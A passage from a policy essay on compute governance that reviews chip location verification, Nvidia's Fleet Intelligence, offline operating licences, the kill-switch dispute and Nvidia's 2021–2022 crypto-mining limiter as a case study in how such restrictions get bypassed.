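Suppose the smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Tokyo to answer for the chip in Shanghai. The computer can't sign the random number, so it has to forward it to Shanghai and wait for the signed reply, and the landmark measures the extra delay. This protection depends on the chip signing every timed challenge. If the chip proved its identity only once and the CPU answered the timed pings, the smuggler could give the CPU's session credentials to the computer in Tokyo. The unsigned design document guards against this by letting the CPU relay signed messages but not create them.

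If the smuggler has copied the chip's private key, the computer in Tokyo can sign the number itself. Its reply arrives in 9 milliseconds with a valid signature, so the landmark cannot detect the swap. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) quotes James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, as saying that Nvidia's key sits on the chip itself and is very hard to remove. But one successful extraction lets the smuggler move that chip freely from then on, unless the maker revokes its certificate.

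Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by their manufacturing flaws instead. In their test, parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and their order differs slightly from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a new starting number each time, which changes the race so the owner can't replay an old result. They ran the test on 24 Nvidia H200s and matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip, or 100% when they took the better of two runs.

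A sample of 24 is small, and Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that a fingerprint survives changes in temperature or a journey by truck. I think timing is a bigger obstacle.

 

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner who found a way to speed up the race could hide a similar distance. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful as a separate identity check than as part of the timed reply.

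*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that a verifier could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A copied key would not be enough to pass this check, though staff would have to recognise a convincing replica.

Copying a chip's key is still far harder than fooling a human inspector. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the right serial-number stickers. A replica can't sign a reply to a ping, so a ping would have exposed it.

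In some designs the chip, rather than the landmark, measures the signal delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the chip's security processor could measure its own distance from the landmark and then certify only that it is in a permitted area, without revealing where. The landmark then has to prove its identity too. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private data centre could otherwise set up fake landmarks next to the chip.

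### The H100 prototype and the accuracy figures

By July 2025 a small team had demonstrated the basic method on an H100. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) quotes the team describing themselves as "generalist software engineers" who built the prototype in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, as landmarks. Neither article names the builders or gives the prototype's measured error.

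Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", which seems fair. The prototype is good evidence that the H100 needs no new hardware for a location check, but it doesn't show how well the check would work against an owner trying to cheat.

The accuracy figures in the political debate are for the method in general. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives about 50 miles (80 km). Both groups campaign for the Chip Security Act, but their figures are close to the academic results. Sheng and colleagues located machines to within 100 km across a large part of the area they tested, and the unsigned design document cites similar accuracy in Europe with 80 landmarks and in the United States with 450. IAPS reports that recent algorithms have brought the median error below 10 km where landmark coverage is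 excellent.

A median error of 60 miles means half the errors are larger. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the method would be almost perfect at identifying the country. That is plausible for a chip in Malaysia, which is more than 1,000 km from mainland China, but not for one in Gdansk, which is close to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. In 2024 IAPS thought that a few dozen landmarks might be enough and that the whole scheme could cost under $1 million over several years. Later estimates are higher. Transformer reports 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each. Avellar and Grunewald likewise give $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million for the firmware. They also note that the method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip without power or a network connection can't reply.

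### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia was developing its own version by late 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported on December 9 that the company had demonstrated the feature privately but not yet released it. It would be an optional software update that uses the chips' confidential-computing functions. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software times messages to Nvidia's own servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. TechInformed adds that the customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the customer's machines and uses readings from the GPUs.

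Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence mainly as a way to keep large numbers of GPUs healthy. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes an opt-in service that helps operators spot failing parts and inconsistent software settings, with a dashboard that also displays the GPUs' location. Nvidia told customers at the time that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and open source and also uses cryptography to verify the GPUs' integrity.

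On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The requirement doesn't cover all foreign cloud providers, and the announcement doesn't mention banks or universities abroad that run their own chips.

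Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, Mulligan cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. Customers who used Fleet Intelligence before the announcement had chosen to install it, so they are presumably not the ones investigators worry about most. The new requirement could reach some customers who would not have installed it voluntarily.

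Buyers may accept the tool if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to use it if that helped customers win approval.

The functions Nvidia advertises for Fleet Intelligence don't include identifying which model a customer is running on a chip. Its integrity check, like attestation in general, doesn't cover the model's weights.

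Health readings might reveal a little more. During a six-hour test on a gaming GPU, Alpay and Alpay recorded 100% utilisation, 26.5 gigabytes of memory in use, 62 °C and 384 watts with Nvidia's standard monitoring tool. Those readings show that the chip was busy, but not that it was running a timing experiment. If Fleet Intelligence collects similar readings often enough, an analyst might distinguish training from inference, or guess a model's size from the memory it occupies. But a stolen copy of a model is the same size as the original and does the same arithmetic, so even very detailed readings would look the same for both.

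Because the agent is open source, customers can check what it sends, which should ease fears of spying. But a dishonest owner can also modify it, so any reading that the chip doesn't sign is only as trustworthy as the owner.

### What location reveals about a stolen model

Even a perfectly accurate location check wouldn't reveal the theft of a model, because the thief, unlike a chip smuggler, only has to move a file. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports location checks, told Mulligan that they "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". He meant this as reassurance about privacy, but the checks would also reveal nothing about what a thief runs on a chip. The unsigned design document also excludes rented chips in permitted countries and chips made in China.

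Location records could still help an investigation that began with other evidence. If a developer discovered the theft and traced suspicious traffic to a city, and the government kept a register of chips, investigators could look up which owners had suitable hardware nearby. They could also look for chips whose usual delay changed soon after the theft, which IAPS lists as a sign that someone has moved them. In a city with tens of thousands of AI chips, the search would produce a long list of mostly innocent owners. The list would also miss an intruder using eight second-hand H100s with no network connection, since those chips never respond to a ping.

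To hinder that intruder, the chips would have to shut down or slow down when they can't verify their location, which IAPS calls "region locking". Each chip would then need a trustworthy clock to measure how long ago it last passed a check.

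## Licences that a chip must hold before it will work

An offline licence does not need a trustworthy clock if it counts work instead of time. The regulator signs a file that permits one chip to do a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies another file. The chip needs no network connection, so the owner could load the licence from a memory stick.

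O'Gara and colleagues point out that an offline licence is unrelated to an export licence. An offline licence is a file that the chip reads, while an export licence is a government's permission to ship the chip, and a chip could have either without the other.

### Petrie's firmware design

CNAS and RAND outlined the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gave the first detailed design that April. Petrie wanted the simplest version that a firmware update could bring to chips already in use.

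Each licence contains the ID of one chip, a serial number and an allowance in clock cycles, which are the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.8 billion ticks per second, roughly the speed of an H100, that is a little over six days of running. The chip uses the licence like this:

1. At start-up, the chip checks that its maker signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in memory for a licence that has this chip's ID, a valid signature from the regulator, and a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before.
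3. If there is none, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. The design only has to turn a chip on or off, so it doesn't need to detect what the chip is computing. Petrie therefore thought it would be simpler to build than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia shipped in 2021, which users defeated. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

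If an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its performance, as in RAND's version, instead of halting, a thief could still use it to run a stolen model on a small scale. Eight H100s that could otherwise generate five billion tokens a month would still generate about 50 million. That would be too few for a rival service, but enough to give the thief a few hundred answers about breaking into a network.

### Old firmware and used licences

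The easiest way to escape the rule is to load firmware from before the rule existed. The maker signed that firmware, so the signature check alone won't catch it. Petrie relies on rollback protection, which stores in memory a minimum version number that the owner can raise but not lower. Once an owner has installed the licensing firmware and raised the minimum, the chip rejects anything older. The regulator can ask for an attestation that the minimum has gone up.

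This protection does not help if a later release has a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, because a smuggler can stay on that release and ignore the maker's fix. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes blocking any chip that has not installed an update within, for example, three months. This would work only if the flaw didn't also disable the block.

Licences must also be impossible to reuse, or an owner would need only one. The chip's ID stops the owner from copying a licence to other chips, and the record of serial numbers stops the same chip from accepting it twice, provided that the owner can't erase the record. Ordinary flash memory is too easy to rewrite, so Petrie suggests electronic fuses, which the chip can burn but not restore.

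Fuses are scarce, though. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence burns one bit, a chip with 20 spare bits and a working life of five years needs licences that last about 90 days. Restarts use up the bits faster, because a chip that loses power also loses its record of the time left on its current licence. An owner who reboots a server two weeks into a 90-day licence loses the other eleven weeks and has to use another licence.

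Petrie describes an alternative that needs no permanent record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number. The owner passes this to the regulator, whose system signs it and sends it back. An old licence won't work because it contains the wrong number. But the owner must be able to reach the regulator whenever the chip starts.

An owner might instead hoard unused licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its previous ones.

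Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Someone might tamper with the wires that carry the clock signal so that the counter falls too slowly. The chip could compare several of its clocks and discard the remaining allowance if they disagree. Petrie offers less guidance on stopping an attacker who disables the halting mechanism itself, because the defence would depend on how the maker built that mechanism.

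Petrie worries most about attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. An attack that takes a skilled technician a week per chip is poorly suited to equipping a data centre. But someone running a stolen model may need only eight chips, which would take the technician two months.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that makes each chip much harder to unlock. The firmware version has one licence check to defeat, while the later design has thousands of security blocks, each with its own check. Each block also controls something the chip needs to work, such as a switch that sends data left or right. An attacker who disables the check in one block gains almost nothing, and may break part of the chip by damaging the switch.

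Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in a chip the size of an H100, which has 80 billion. The blocks use the random-number method, and their allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on. They store only the regulator's public key, so an attacker who scans them finds no secret to copy.

Petrie's stated goal is still to protect large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, against opponents such as a secret project with $1 billion to spend. The design would also hinder a thief with eight chips, who would have to make thousands of precise repairs to each one. The design can't help with chips that already exist.

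### Who holds the signing key

All of these protections fail if someone obtains the regulator's private key, because that person can sign valid licences for any chip that accepts the key's signature. The key is a few dozen bytes, so a thief could copy it far more quickly than a model's weights. However, the key is easier to guard than weights are. A developer has to load weights onto every chip that runs the model, but a regulator can keep the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs licences without releasing the key.

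Petrie also proposes dividing the power to sign licences. Chips could require signatures from, say, two thirds of an approved group of regulators, so a thief or a corrupt official would need several keys to issue a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* extends this idea to a quorum of states, which would jointly set the rules that chips enforce.

Recovering from a leak of the private key that signs licences depends on where the chip keeps the matching public key. In the firmware design, an update can replace the public key, though an owner who already has forged licences has no reason to install it. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it. Petrie therefore recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that one leak doesn't unlock them all.

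The chip maker's own key needs equal protection, since whoever holds it can sign firmware that leaves out the licence check. Petrie wants regulators, not chip makers, to decide who gets a licence, because a maker might hesitate to refuse its own customers. But in the firmware design, the maker could still remove the check.

Losing the keys would be as bad as leaking them, because if an attacker destroyed every copy, no one could issue another licence and all the chips that depended on them would eventually stop for good. The 2025 design calls for encrypted backups stored in several places. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes offline licences as a "controllable pause button" for governments, also names forged licences as a major risk and calls for secure key management.

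### A chip diverted with 90 days left

Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur has an H100 with 90 days left on its licence, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ clock cycles. An employee secretly sells the chip to someone abroad who wants to use it to run a stolen model with 70 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model just fits in the chip's memory.

If the 90 days are what remains of a licence already in use, the chip arrives unable to compute, because the employee has to unplug it to ship it and unplugging it erases the allowance.

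But Petrie suggests storing several licences on a chip so that honest owners don't face interruptions. Suppose the allowance consists of 14 licences of 10¹⁵ cycles each, and the chip has just started the first. If the buyer unplugs the chip, they lose that licence but keep the other 13, which provide about 83 days of running. The counter falls only while the chip is on, so the buyer could store it for two years and still have 83 days. Running at a tenth of its rated speed, the chip would generate about ten billion tokens in that time.

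With the random-number method, the chip again arrives with no allowance, so the buyer has to request a new licence from the regulator through the bank's account. If the employee keeps forwarding requests, the regulator will keep signing them, because a random number doesn't reveal where the chip is. The regulator would need a location check or an inspection of the bank to discover the sale.

If an inspector notices the empty slot on the tenth day, the regulator can refuse any further licences for that chip, but it can't cancel the ones already stored on it. There is no remote shut-off command, and the buyer could evade one anyway by keeping the chip off the network, so the regulator has to wait for the allowance to run out.

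Shorter licences would reduce the wait. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day in calculations for the 2025 design, but also recommends making each licence valid long enough, perhaps days, to outlast a network failure. The right length therefore depends on how much disruption honest owners will tolerate and how much a thief could do before the licence ran out.

### Licensing the chip or licensing the model

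If the employee runs the stolen model on the bank's chip in the bank's own server room, none of these delays matter, because the chip has a valid licence and will run any model for as long as the bank renews the licence. Petrie would let the regulator ask applicants what they want the chip for, but a thief can give any plausible answer.

A regulator who knew of the theft but not which chips the thief was using would have few options. Petrie notes that regulators could delay licences broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. Such a delay might eventually stop both the thief and every honest owner of a licensed chip in the area.

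Limiting computation doesn't separate the thief from other customers either. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving chips a budget in FLOP, so that training runs above a certain scale need fresh approval. Running Llama 3.1-405B for a month on eight H100s, at a tenth of their rated speed, uses about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 1/2,000 of the EU's training threshold, and an ordinary business running its own chatbot might use the same amount.

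A licence for a particular workload or model would be more useful. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes licences that a chip would need only for computations with specified technical properties, such as those above a compute threshold. The 2025 off-switch paper mentions licences that permit only specific model weights, but leaves them to future work. The chip would have to identify which model it was running, which the counter in Petrie's designs can't do.

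*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies licences to a deployed AI agent. People affected by the agent would pledge units of a special currency for or against its continued operation. If supporters won by a large enough margin, the deployer would receive a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, and the process would repeat when the licence expired. This might restrain a company that deploys an agent openly, but not a thief who copied the agent to other chips with ordinary licences, because those chips could run it without the agent's licence.

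### Foster's start-up lock

Bill Foster originally wanted the Chip Security Act to include a lock of this kind. Ten days before the act reached the House, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping chips from booting if they are not properly licensed under export controls. The lock would be technically harder than the location check, but Foster said it was time to ask chip makers how they would build it.

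The lock would have connected the two meanings of "licence", because a chip would have needed some digital proof that its export was lawful. Reuters described the rule as applying at start-up. A chip that checks its licence only at start-up can run for as long as its owner keeps the power on, so the plan would also have needed something like Petrie's counter.

The bill that Foster and Huizenga introduced kept only a study of such controls. Later drafts dropped the study and stated that the bill created no duty to require a kill switch.

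### The dispute over kill switches

Less than three months after Foster described the plan, it became a problem for Nvidia in China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking and cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely.

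Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would allow remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. But by August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). It isn't clear how much the suspicion of backdoors contributed to the notices.

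Nvidia made its full argument in the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to operate it could shut down machines that depend on the chips. Nvidia's GPUs are used in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centres. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper chip as proof that a government backdoor can weaken security and destroy customers' trust.

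CNAS argued in 2024 that operating licences need no insecure backdoor, and Petrie's designs show why. An attacker who broke into a data centre's network could not switch off its licensed chips by sending a command, because the licensing system accepts only signed permissions to keep working. The Clipper comparison doesn't fit well either, since Clipper's backdoor was for reading private messages and a licence check doesn't reveal the user's data.

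Chips that reject unsigned firmware already refuse to work under a condition that their owners can't change. O'Gara and colleagues describe this kind of start-up check as an extreme form of throttling. In December 2024, CNAS cited Apple's Secure Enclave, which does a similar job in iPhones, as a reliable control that protects customers' privacy.

A signature check at start-up doesn't let Nvidia shut down a customer who hasn't altered the firmware. If chips needed a new licence every few weeks, the regulator could shut down such a customer by letting the current licence expire, without sending the chips a signal. A hospital that lost its licence in a diplomatic dispute would still lose the use of its computers. An attacker who blocked renewals could also stop machines once their current licences ran out.

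CNAS would apply licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which would spare most scanners and radar systems. Requiring several governments to sign licences would make it harder for one of them to misuse the system, but each government would first have to accept that others could cut off its chips. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, not technical, because many states will refuse to give a foreign authority that much leverage. China's reaction to the H20, which Nvidia says has no such control, suggests that Ansari is right.

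Some designs go further and destroy the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes an enclosure that wipes the chip's secrets if someone tampers with it and, optionally, blows microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. The design keeps this system separate from the processor that communicates with the outside world, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### What exists today

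No AI accelerator appears to enforce such a licence today. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still requiring research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A weaker licence check built on existing attestation functions could come sooner, but a state with physical access to the chip could defeat it.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced controls other than licences. It introduced a requirement to use Fleet Intelligence, and it is hiring a chief compliance officer and setting up a team to assess the security risks of its products and customers, according to *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026).

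To make licensing attractive to chip makers, CNAS proposed that the US government promise in advance to loosen export rules for chips with specified security features, so that makers would fund the engineering themselves. It also suggested putting early licensing firmware on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion.

The closest commercial precedent that O'Gara and colleagues found is Intel On Demand, which let buyers of some Xeon server processors pay to unlock features already in the hardware. Customers could buy a feature permanently or pay by usage. The locks covered optional extras, such as circuits that speed up data transfer, and the processor still worked without a licence.

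Intel has apparently abandoned the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Critics had complained that customers were paying twice for the same hardware. Because the complaint was about price, it is little evidence of how well a licence would withstand a smuggler, but it does suggest that buyers resent being locked out of part of a chip they have paid for.

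## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

A licence that shuts down a chip also stops its owner's lawful work. In February 2021 Nvidia tried a narrower limit on its consumer graphics cards, meant to slow mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum without affecting other uses. By May 2022 miners could mine at full speed on most of the limited cards. The limit had nothing to do with AI, but it is a rare field test because Nvidia sold it in shops and some buyers tried to break it, whereas most of the designs described so far exist only on paper or as prototypes.

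### How the limit worked

Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid miners for repetitive calculation. A miner's computer tried one number after another, computing a hash each time, until a hash met the network's target. Miners earned more with a higher hash rate (the number of tries per second), and graphics cards were good at this work. When the price of Ethereum rose sharply, miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find one.

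Nvidia announced its remedy on February 18, 2021. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the driver for the new RTX 3060 card would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. (A driver is the software through which a computer's operating system uses the card.)

Nvidia kept the details secret, but the general idea is clear. Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*), so its speed depends on how fast the memory can deliver data. This pattern makes mining easy to distinguish from games and even from other computing jobs. Smith had not seen the limit slow anything else on the RTX 3060.

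Nvidia's spokesman said on February 19 that miners couldn't remove the limit by installing a different driver, because a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented it (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia*). The company also told PC Gamer that end users could not remove the limit (PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). In early March a false rumour spread that Chinese miners had cracked it. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* reported that industry experts thought cracking it was almost impossible.

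### The driver Nvidia released by mistake

Nvidia then broke the limit itself in March 2021, when it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the throttling code. With this driver, an RTX 3060 could mine at full speed, about 50 million hashes per second (MH/s). Nvidia said it had accidentally included "code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating online.

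The signature check could not block the driver, because Nvidia had signed it. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Smith put the profit from mining on an RTX 3060 without the limit at around $5 a day.

The driver did limited damage. It was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of its other checks for mining still worked. Wccftech reported that it removed the limit on only a single card, which made it much less useful to a mining farm.

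A later driver, version 466.27, reinstated the limit, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. But owners who already had the March driver had no reason to replace it, so in May Nvidia began shipping revised cards with a new device ID and firmware that required a minimum driver version. TechPowerUp found that a revised RTX 3060 mined at about 21 MH/s from the start, whereas the original had started at 40 MH/s and slowed down after a while. Game performance was unchanged.

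The version minimum alone might not have blocked the faulty driver, because that driver has a higher version number than the one that repaired it. The new device ID presumably blocked it, since a driver from March would not have recognised the new cards. A chip maker that relies on rollback protection, which also works by version number, would have to set its minimum above the number of any faulty release.

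### The workarounds of 2021 and the unlock of 2022

In the same month Nvidia extended the limit to three more powerful cards, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, under the label "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling's announcement for Nvidia, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, specified that the limit applied only to newly made cards, not to those customers already owned.

Miners recovered their speed in stages. In August 2021 they reached up to 70% of the original rate, compared with the 50% that Nvidia intended, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). In October the mining program T-Rex let them use the remaining 30% to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time. Ethereum mining was still slower than normal, but a card could now earn most of what it would have earned without the limit.

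Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, nevertheless said in December that a complete unlock would not be possible.

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* reported that the group claimed to have spent a week on the company's servers and taken at least a terabyte of data, and that it demanded Nvidia remove the mining limit. The group released a file of all Nvidia employees' password hashes, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, and offered to sell a tool for removing the limit. Digital Trends gives the asking price as $1 million.

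The full unlock came from NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, on May 7, 2022. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that outside testers confirmed it. The software restored 100% of the mining speed on every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limit. Twelve days later, NiceHash had restored 90% of the mining speed on those two cards (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022)).

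Nobody has established a link between the unlock and the theft three months earlier. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* notes that NiceHash did not disclose how its software worked. The hackers seem not to have published their own bypass before police arrested several suspects, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

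In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and soon afterwards Nvidia dropped the limit from its drivers.

### Money and time

At the profit Smith reported, halving the hash rate cost a miner at least $2.50 per card per day. Someone with 1,000 cards could therefore gain about $900,000 a year by removing the limit, which makes the hackers' price look less absurd (although mining had become less profitable by 2022). A software unlock also costs almost nothing to copy, so once one company had written it, anyone with the right card could download it. In designing licences, Petrie worries most about this kind of cheap attack on thousands of chips.

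The limit did delay miners. After the relabelled cards launched in May 2021, miners took about three months to get from 50% to 70% of full mining speed and almost a year to reach 100%. A comparable delay would matter for AI, since a stolen model loses much of its advantage in a year as better ones come out. But the delay starts when the chips go on sale, so someone who steals a model after a working bypass has spread can use it at once.

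It is hard to say whether the delay changed what miners bought. NiceHash claimed that the limit "did not discourage miners at all" (Notebookcheck), but NiceHash sells to miners and had just bypassed the limit. Nvidia admitted that it didn't know what share of its gaming cards went to miners. It had hoped miners would buy its dedicated mining processors instead, but ForkLog reports that sales of those processors fell by 60% in one quarter of 2021, to $105 million. TechPowerUp attributes the end of the card shortage to the crash in cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's switch away from mining.

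### Recognising a job by its pattern

The public record doesn't show whether the programs that got around Nvidia's limit disguised the mining or disabled the check. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the lesson people often draw from it, that a restriction based on recognising a pattern encourages users to disguise the pattern.

The limit also shows that a chip's ability to recognize a workload can be narrow. By June 2021, the limit on new cards slowed mining of two currencies besides Ethereum, namely Ethereum Classic and Ergo. In the same tests, a card mined Conflux at its full expected rate of 97 MH/s (Guru3D). A miner could avoid the limit by switching to a currency it didn't slow, if that currency paid well enough.

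Language models would be harder to single out than Ethereum mining. A miner cannot change the calculation much, because a hash must be exactly right, but a model's operator can round the numbers or rearrange the work and still get useful answers. This gives the operator more ways to disguise the job. The main operation in inference, multiplying large tables of numbers, is also common in training and scientific computing, so a limit would be more likely to slow honest users.

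Nvidia was also willing to slow every Ethereum miner. A chip that slowed a stolen model would slow the developer's own copy too, because it could not distinguish the two, and so would be useless to the developer's customers.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a Princeton design that restricts parts of the chip's memory system that language models need more than most other programs do, so it does not have to recognise the job. For example, it can delay replies from the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, multiplying this delay by eight slowed the main calculation in token generation by 80%. The same delay had little effect on reading the prompt, for which other restrictions worked better. Six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing slowed far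 less, except for one program under one of the restrictions.

Disguise would not help much here, because the model would still need the memory. But there must be a way to decide when to apply the restriction, and Ma and Forzani leave that problem to others. They mention a signed command from a trusted authority as one option, but acknowledge that an adversary might block it. The intruder could block it by unplugging the network cable. If the command got through and slowed the eight H100s by the same 80%, they would still generate about a billion tokens a month, down from five billion.

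### Where the comparison fails

Nvidia's limit was a commercial measure with modest aims. Besides helping gamers, Nvidia had an interest in steering miners toward more expensive products and avoiding a glut of used cards when the boom ended, as had happened in 2018. It never limited its flagship, the RTX 3090, because the card's high price already made it less attractive to miners. Halving the speed was enough for Nvidia's purposes because it made mining less profitable. The same reduction would not stop the intruder, who would still get 2.5 billion tokens a month and may not care about profit.

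Anyone could buy a gaming card, try to bypass the limit at home and compare notes online, and a company could openly advertise a bypass. Fewer people own data-centre chips, and those who hold them under an export licence risk losing access to more if they tamper with them. Both differences should make a bypass slower to develop and spread, though they would do less to deter a government or a criminal group that had already stolen a model.

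The most important difference is better security, though this has only partly been achieved. The mining limit depended heavily on a driver running on the owner's computer. A data-centre chip could enforce a rule in its own protected firmware, and Petrie says public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features that offline licences need. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that whoever controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the H100's activity counters. If a limit relied on those counters to recognise a job, the person it was meant to restrain could therefore tamper with it.

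The security module that CNAS proposed would force owners to install fixes, whereas Nvidia could not force fixes on people who had already bought RTX 3060s. CNAS also suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. Miners had a strong incentive to look for such flaws in Nvidia's gaming cards, but none to report them before the cards went on sale.

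## Metering computation and checking what a chip is running

A meter counts all of a chip's work, so unlike Nvidia's mining limit, it doesn't have to identify particular jobs, and an owner gains nothing by disguising a job. But the total shows very little about what the work was for. Finding that out requires other measurements or inspecting the model itself.

### What a meter would count

Operations are the obvious thing to count because the legal thresholds use them. A chip could also count clock cycles, as in Petrie's licences, or the data moving through its memory and network connections. Clock cycles are simple to count but include time the chip spends waiting. Network traffic helps show whether several chips are working on the same job. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and the traffic on its links to other hardware.

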